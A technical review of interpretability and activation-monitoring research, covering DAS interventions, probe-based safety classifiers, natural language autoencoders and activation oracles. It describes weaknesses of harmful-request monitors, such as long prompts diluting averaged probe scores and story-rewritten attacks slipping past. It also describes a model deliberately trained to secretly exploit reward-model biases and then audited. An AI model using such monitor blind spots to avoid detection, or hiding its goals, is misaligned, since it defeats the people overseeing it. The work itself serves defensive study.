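|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Disconnected part only | 0% | 13.9% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

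In the MLP, most of the effect disappeared when the team removed the part of the direction that the output matrix maps to zero. Swapping the whole MLP activation made the model slightly more confident. The residual stream direction passed both checks. No direction there is disconnected from every later component, so for the first check the team removed the part that three attention heads important for the task can't read. The test prompts used new names and sentence templates, so overfitting doesn't explain the MLP result.

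### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these directions illusions. They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later weights ignore, so a genuine direction will often have a disconnected part too.

Their example is another network from Makelov's paper, with h = (x, 0, x) and output 2h₂ + h₃. The third unit is the obvious path from input to output. But removing the disconnected part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping with this vector has only 20% of the original effect. The direction (0, 0, 1) therefore fails the test, although Makelov's team regard it as genuine.

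By the same calculation, the dormant-path direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 keeps 40% of its effect, so the test ranks the two directions in the wrong order. Rescaling what remains to unit length, as Makelov's code does, gives both directions 100%, because both become (0, 2, 1)/√5, the only direction that affects the output. The test can't distinguish them in this network, though it works in the two-unit example, where removing h₁ leaves a direction with no effect.

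Wu and colleagues also point out that swapping the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they would count as finding nothing. The logit measure can exaggerate small changes. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure shows a drop of about 50%, though the prediction stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that 46.7% is still large for one component, since three like it would be enough to change the answer.

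A second experiment by Makelov's team, on factual recall, is easier to criticize because they trained each direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. According to the reply, such a direction only has to return the source's answer and probably wouldn't work for other facts.

The two teams agree about the residual stream, where the reply's own DAS direction changed the answer about 70% of the time. Both also found little sign that the MLP matters for the task. Makelov's team considered the possibility that the MLP contains two real paths that normally cancel, but thought it less likely. Their best evidence against it is that they found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which can't contain anything learned about names.

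### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS searches only linear subspaces. A more general version applies an invertible function φ to the activation, swaps some of the resulting coordinates and then applies the inverse of φ. A nonlinear φ can find concepts that a linear one misses, but it can also do much of the computation itself.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on φ, any algorithm can be matched to any network. The proof makes five assumptions:

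- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation can produce each possible output.
- The steps of the algorithm fit the order of the network's layers.
- The network gives correct answers on the task.

The second assumption means each activation identifies its input. A sufficiently flexible φ can therefore in effect recover both prompts, compute the algorithm's answer and output an activation that produces that answer.

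Their experiments show that gradient descent can find such maps, even without the last assumption. On IOI, a nonlinear φ reached 100% interchange accuracy in Pythia models with random weights. With an eight-layer φ, interchange accuracy for Pythia-410M was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. With linear maps, interchange accuracy followed the model's own task accuracy more closely but sometimes exceeded it.

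Arad and colleagues report that in a later competition on MIB, nonlinear methods substantially improved scores for locating concepts. The scores alone can't show whether this is because models represent some concepts nonlinearly or because the methods computed more of the concept themselves instead of finding it in the model.

### Restrictions that restore meaning

The simplest restriction is to allow only linear maps, which rules out the lookup argument but assumes that the model represents the concept linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no variable in a pretrained language model was known to be both causal and nonlinear, though researchers have found nonlinear representations in small recurrent networks.

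If a researcher allows nonlinear maps, it is important to test them on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear maps failed when the names used for testing differed from those used for training. Another check is to run the same search on a model with random weights, where a high score must come from the map.

Linear maps can mislead even when all the directions involved are active on ordinary text. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records the gender of a sentence's subject but connects to nothing. The model already has a direction for grammatical number, which determines whether the model writes "is" or "are". A linear map can link the neuron to that direction, so that gender appears to control the verb.

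For example, suppose the coordinates are (gender, number), with "the man" at (−1, −1) and "the woman" at (1, −1). Swapping the component along (1, 1) from "the woman" into "the man" gives (0, 0), which is only halfway to a plural. Unlike a rotation, a general linear map can read along one direction and write along another. If it reads only gender and writes along (1, 1), the same swap gives (1, 1) and the verb becomes "are". This is also the activation for "the women", so it would not look unusual.

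In this case, running the unaltered model would disprove the hypothesis, since the model writes "the woman is". This kind of spurious link is harder to spot when the hypothesized algorithm gives the same answers as the model. The researchers found such links in pretrained models, in subject-verb agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

Ruling them out takes evidence about how the model itself writes and reads the direction. Makelov's team identified the attention heads that write to their DAS direction in the residual stream, then calculated which direction most affects the later heads that choose between the names. This second direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the DAS direction, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions.

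## Building monitors and explainers that read activations

A monitor for harmful requests only has to detect a concept, so a local objective is a natural choice. Anthropic and Google have both built production monitors around probes. Explaining an activation in words is harder because nobody has the correct explanation to train on. Developers have to train on a substitute task, either rebuilding the activation from its description or answering questions about the model.

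### Probes, retrained layers and separate classifiers

In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, compared three ways to detect prompts that seek instructions for biological weapons:

- A linear probe learns harmful-or-harmless labels from the frozen model's activations, and no gradient passes through the model.
- A partly retrained classifier shares the guarded model's early layers but has its own copy of the last layer or layers. It learns to write "harmful" or "not", and the gradient passes only through the copied layers.
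- A fully trained classifier is a separate language model, and the gradient passes through all of it.

In each case the target is a label rather than the guarded model's output, so even the fully trained classifier isn't end-to-end in the sense used for SAEs.

The team trained all three on about 70,000 synthetic prompts. The test prompts included new disguises and attacks that people had written against other classifiers. The score averages the detection rate over false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%.

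| Classifier | Added compute | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average activation | 0.1% | Below a separate classifier that adds 0.6% |
| Probe with a moving average of token scores | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers that add 2% and 9% |
| Last layer retrained | 4.25% | About equal to a separate classifier that adds 25% |
| Full-size separate classifier | 100% | Highest |

The figures for the probes and the retrained layer are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the architecture confidential. Retraining up to 16 layers was not clearly better than retraining one.

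Loss on held-out synthetic data predicted these scores poorly. The partly retrained classifiers had much higher loss than separate classifiers that did equally well on the test. The team suggests that features from a larger model generalize better to unfamiliar prompts. If so, starting from a large model's representations matters more here than how many layers the gradient reaches.

### One label for a whole conversation

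A monitor that runs while the model is writing has to score every token, but the training label covers the whole conversation. Ordinary cross-entropy would penalize the probe for calling a harmless opening harmless if the conversation later turned harmful. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, avoid this by weighting the loss toward the tokens with the highest scores:

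loss = Σₜ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(zₜ)), where wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ/τ)

Here y is the label, BCE is the cross-entropy for a yes/no label, zₜ is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens, and τ is 1. Suppose a harmful conversation has two scored positions, a harmless one with a score of −3 and a harmful one with a score of 3. The unweighted average of the losses is 1.55, nearly all of it from the harmless position, while the weighted loss is 0.06. In a harmless conversation, the same weighting means that a single confident false alarm produces a large loss.

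The probe reads all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 at once. About 1.4% of attacks in a set of 7,000 exchanges succeeded when the threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. A fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 did only slightly better. Probes that read fewer layers did worse, as did probes trained without the weighting or the averaging. However, the all-layer probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the fine-tuned classifiers did. Averaging its score with Haiku's worked much better than using either alone, probably because the two make different mistakes.

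### Compute per million tokens

A language model with N parameters takes about 2N arithmetic operations per token, and a linear probe on L layers of d dimensions takes 2Ld. The table applies these formulas to a guarded model with 27 billion parameters, 46 layers and 4,096 dimensions.

| Monitor | Operations per million tokens (trillions) | Share of guarded model |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifier of equal size | 54,000 | 100% |
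| Separate classifier, 4 billion parameters | 8,000 | 15% |
| One retrained layer | 1,170 | 2.2% |
| Probe on all layers | 0.38 | 0.0007% |
| Probe, then the 4-billion classifier on 5.5% of tokens | 440 | 0.8% |

The last row is a cascade, in which the probe screens everything and passes suspicious conversations to a stronger classifier. The 5.5% is the share of traffic that Anthropic's probe passed on in production. The real figure is higher if suspicious conversations are longer than average. Anthropic puts the added compute of its own cascade at about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which used separately trained classifiers throughout.

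### Refusals in production

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran the cascade on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025 and compared it with three systems without a probe.

| System | Compute relative to the older system | Production refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
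| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The paper compares the 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for the original system. The improvement is much smaller against the team's own version of that system, and the cascade without a probe refused slightly less. The probe's clear benefit is an eightfold reduction in compute.

It is harder to tell whether the probe also makes the system more secure. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the cascade without a probe. At the rate without a probe, they would find 1.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

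### Probes on long prompts

Probes can fail badly on inputs unlike their training data. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Most of the training prompts were short, but users can send Gemini up to a million tokens.

The table gives error rates in percent. The story attacks are harmful requests that a language model rewrote as narratives.

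| Monitor | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed story attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 47.6 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 43.4 |
| Sum of 20 maximum scores | 1.1 | 82.1 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 38.5 |
| Highest ten-token average | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 42.5 |
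| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 35.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 20.7 |

Averaging fails in long prompts because the harmless tokens outweigh the harmful ones. Suppose 100 harmful tokens score 10 each, all other tokens score −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above zero. A prompt of 1,000 tokens averages 0.1 and is flagged, but a prompt of a million tokens averages about −1 and is missed. Taking the maximum score avoids this dilution, but a long prompt has many more tokens that might score highly by chance. As a compromise, the team selected a probe that averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average.

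Training on long prompts also worked but took 22 times as much compute. Neither remedy helped much with detecting the story attacks, which Flash was better at. The paper says that one probe outperformed all the language models, but in its results that probe has an overall error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A cascade that sent 8% of prompts to Flash had a lower error than Flash alone, though with wide uncertainty.

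### Rebuilding an activation from its description

A monitor answers only the question it was trained on. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed at Anthropic, produce a free-form description instead. They consist of two language models. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a text z, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation:

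loss = E‖h − AR(z)‖², with z sampled from AV(h)

AV is the verbalizer and AR is the reconstructor. The reconstructor trains on this squared error directly. A gradient can't pass through sampled words, so the verbalizer trains with reinforcement learning, using a reward that rises as the error falls. A KL penalty discourages large drift in the verbalizer's wording. The team first scales every activation to unit length, so the description doesn't have to convey the activation's size.

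This objective trains two large models, but it is still local because the guarded model's later layers never run. It is the same as an SAE's reconstruction objective, except that a paragraph of text replaces the latents. The finished NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

### Readable, true and complete

The loss doesn't require the text to be readable. Some early runs produced garbled text while the variance explained kept rising. The team then started training with summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which kept the text coherent, although its quality still declined during training. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

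The descriptions often get details wrong. For a passage about Korean history, one description named a historical source that the passage never mentions. The rate of false claims stayed about the same as reconstruction improved. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Claims that recurred at neighboring tokens were more likely to be true.

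A false detail can lower the loss if the reconstructor has learned to associate it with the right region of activation space. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev as an example. The system's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. As a possible control, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) scores each description with an independent reconstructor as well as the one trained alongside the verbalizer.

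Descriptions can also omit what drives the model's behavior. The 20% to 40% of the variance they miss could include directions with a large effect on the output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the link between descriptions and behavior on a couplet that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end with "rabbit". They edited the description to mention a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. The rhyme changed about half the time.

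Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction is a stricter test, because errors shared by the two reconstructions no longer cancel. The replacement did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently in Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The choice of layer evidently matters. Hao proposes a natural language transcoder in *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, which would describe what happens between two layers instead of the activation at one layer.

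### Predicting text and answering questions

Predictive concept decoders, from Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, replace reconstruction with prediction. An encoder reads the activations for 16 tokens of web text and keeps the 16 strongest of 32,768 learned concepts at each token. A decoder, which is an adapted copy of the model, then has to predict the next 16 tokens:

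loss = −Σₜ log p(sₜ | s₁ … sₜ₋₁, concepts)

Here sₜ is token t of the continuation. The gradient passes through the decoder to the encoder. An extra term reactivates concepts that have stopped firing. The team then freezes the encoder and trains the decoder to answer questions about what the model assumes about a user.

The pretraining target is the actual next text, not the model's own output, so concepts that help predict that text lower the loss even if the model doesn't use them. Huang and colleagues also tried matching the model's predicted probabilities, which gave slightly worse results.

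Activation oracles have no bottleneck of concepts. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, insert activations directly into a language model and fine-tune it to produce the right answer:

loss = −Σₜ log p(answerₜ | question, activations, earlier answer tokens)

The training questions cover the model's system prompt, properties such as sentiment, and the tokens just before or after the activations. Like the concept decoder's loss, the loss on these questions is local because it is computed without running the studied model's later layers, but its targets concern behavior and text instead of the activation's coordinates.

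### Guessing from the input text

An oracle can answer many questions by working out what the input text was and then reasoning about it, which tells a researcher nothing that reading the text wouldn't. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this on factual questions such as which currency a country uses. They compared an oracle-style model, trained to read activations, with the same language model given only the text. The average accuracies were:

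| Model | Reads activations | Reads the text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.68 |

They then trained another model to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama, whose scores on the six kinds of question also average 0.64. The activations clearly carry information, but these questions can't show that they carry anything beyond the text. When the reader and the studied model had learned different facts, the answers often reflected the reader's facts instead of the studied model's.

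A better control is to ask about something absent from the text. Karvonen and colleagues used Gemma models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle had trained only on the original Gemma, so neither the prompt nor the oracle's weights contained the secret. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. A similar test used facts about invented people, with only a name in the prompt. Oracles for open models recovered about 14% of the facts, compared with 5% without oracle training, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 recovered 35%.

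*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tests NLAs on secret-word models. Applying the verbalizer to the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations recovered the secret word for most of the models.

Anthropic's main auditing test of NLAs gives less clear evidence that the descriptions come from the activations. The test used a Haiku 3.5 variant trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The variant secretly exploited those biases. Auditing agents with an NLA identified this motive without seeing the training data, and some of the NLA's descriptions named the study. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the same variant, so the information about the study could have come from its own weights.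 An NLA trained at a later layer did not produce the terms related to reward models, which is some evidence against this explanation.

The concept decoder could do well on some of its tests just by recovering information about the prompt from the activations. In one, the prompt contained a "top-secret shortcut" to a math answer, and the decoder often reported that the model was using it. When asked directly, the model tended to invent a clever trick instead of mentioning the hint. The decoder could have recovered the hint without detecting whether the model used it. A stronger test injected a concept into the activations for the message "Hi.", which gives no clue to the concept. The decoder named directly relevant concepts much more often than the model itself or a similar decoder trained without the bottleneck.

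### Making explanations checkable

The bottleneck lets a researcher trace a decoder's answer back to its concepts. When Huang and colleagues asked why Llama refused harmful requests, about half of the decoder's answers mentioned legal liability, and a concept related to legal contexts was active in 48 of 50 cases. The concept is weak support for those answers, because its description also mentions full stops. Their other example is more convincing. The decoder's output suggested that dates play a part when Llama judges 9.11 to be larger than 9.9, and earlier research had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects such errors.

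With little training data, the bottleneck's concepts scored higher on automated interpretability than an ordinary SAE's. As the data increased, their scores leveled off and a locally trained SAE with 50 active latents overtook them. Scores for SAEs trained on output KL also leveled off. The bottleneck can also discard important information. On one type of jailbreak, removing the bottleneck more than tripled how often the decoder recognized the harmful request.

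Activation oracles have no concepts to inspect. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that they gave vague answers and confidently made things up. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the training questions to discourage guessing. They split a model's written reasoning in two and asked about the second part, choosing questions that are hard to answer from the first part's text but plausibly answerable from its activations. Together with other changes, such as reading five layers at once, this raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance.

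On the secret-word task, keeping only the cases where at least eight of ten sampled answers agreed raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold. Out of 100 cases, that leaves about 18 correct answers instead of 47, so the filter suits an audit better than a monitor that must not miss anything.

Explainers also take more compute than monitors. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing the activation at every token takes roughly 500 times as much compute as running the monitored model. Reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took 576 GPU hours, while Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle for the larger Llama 3.3 70B in 90 hours on newer GPUs.

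If a researcher already knows what to look for, a probe is usually the better choice. Bauer and colleagues found that even oracles with extra training on narrow tasks consistently failed to beat linear probes. NLAs are more useful when researchers don't know what to look for. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and NLA descriptions of its activations kept referring to a Russian-speaking user well before the reply. These descriptions led researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.
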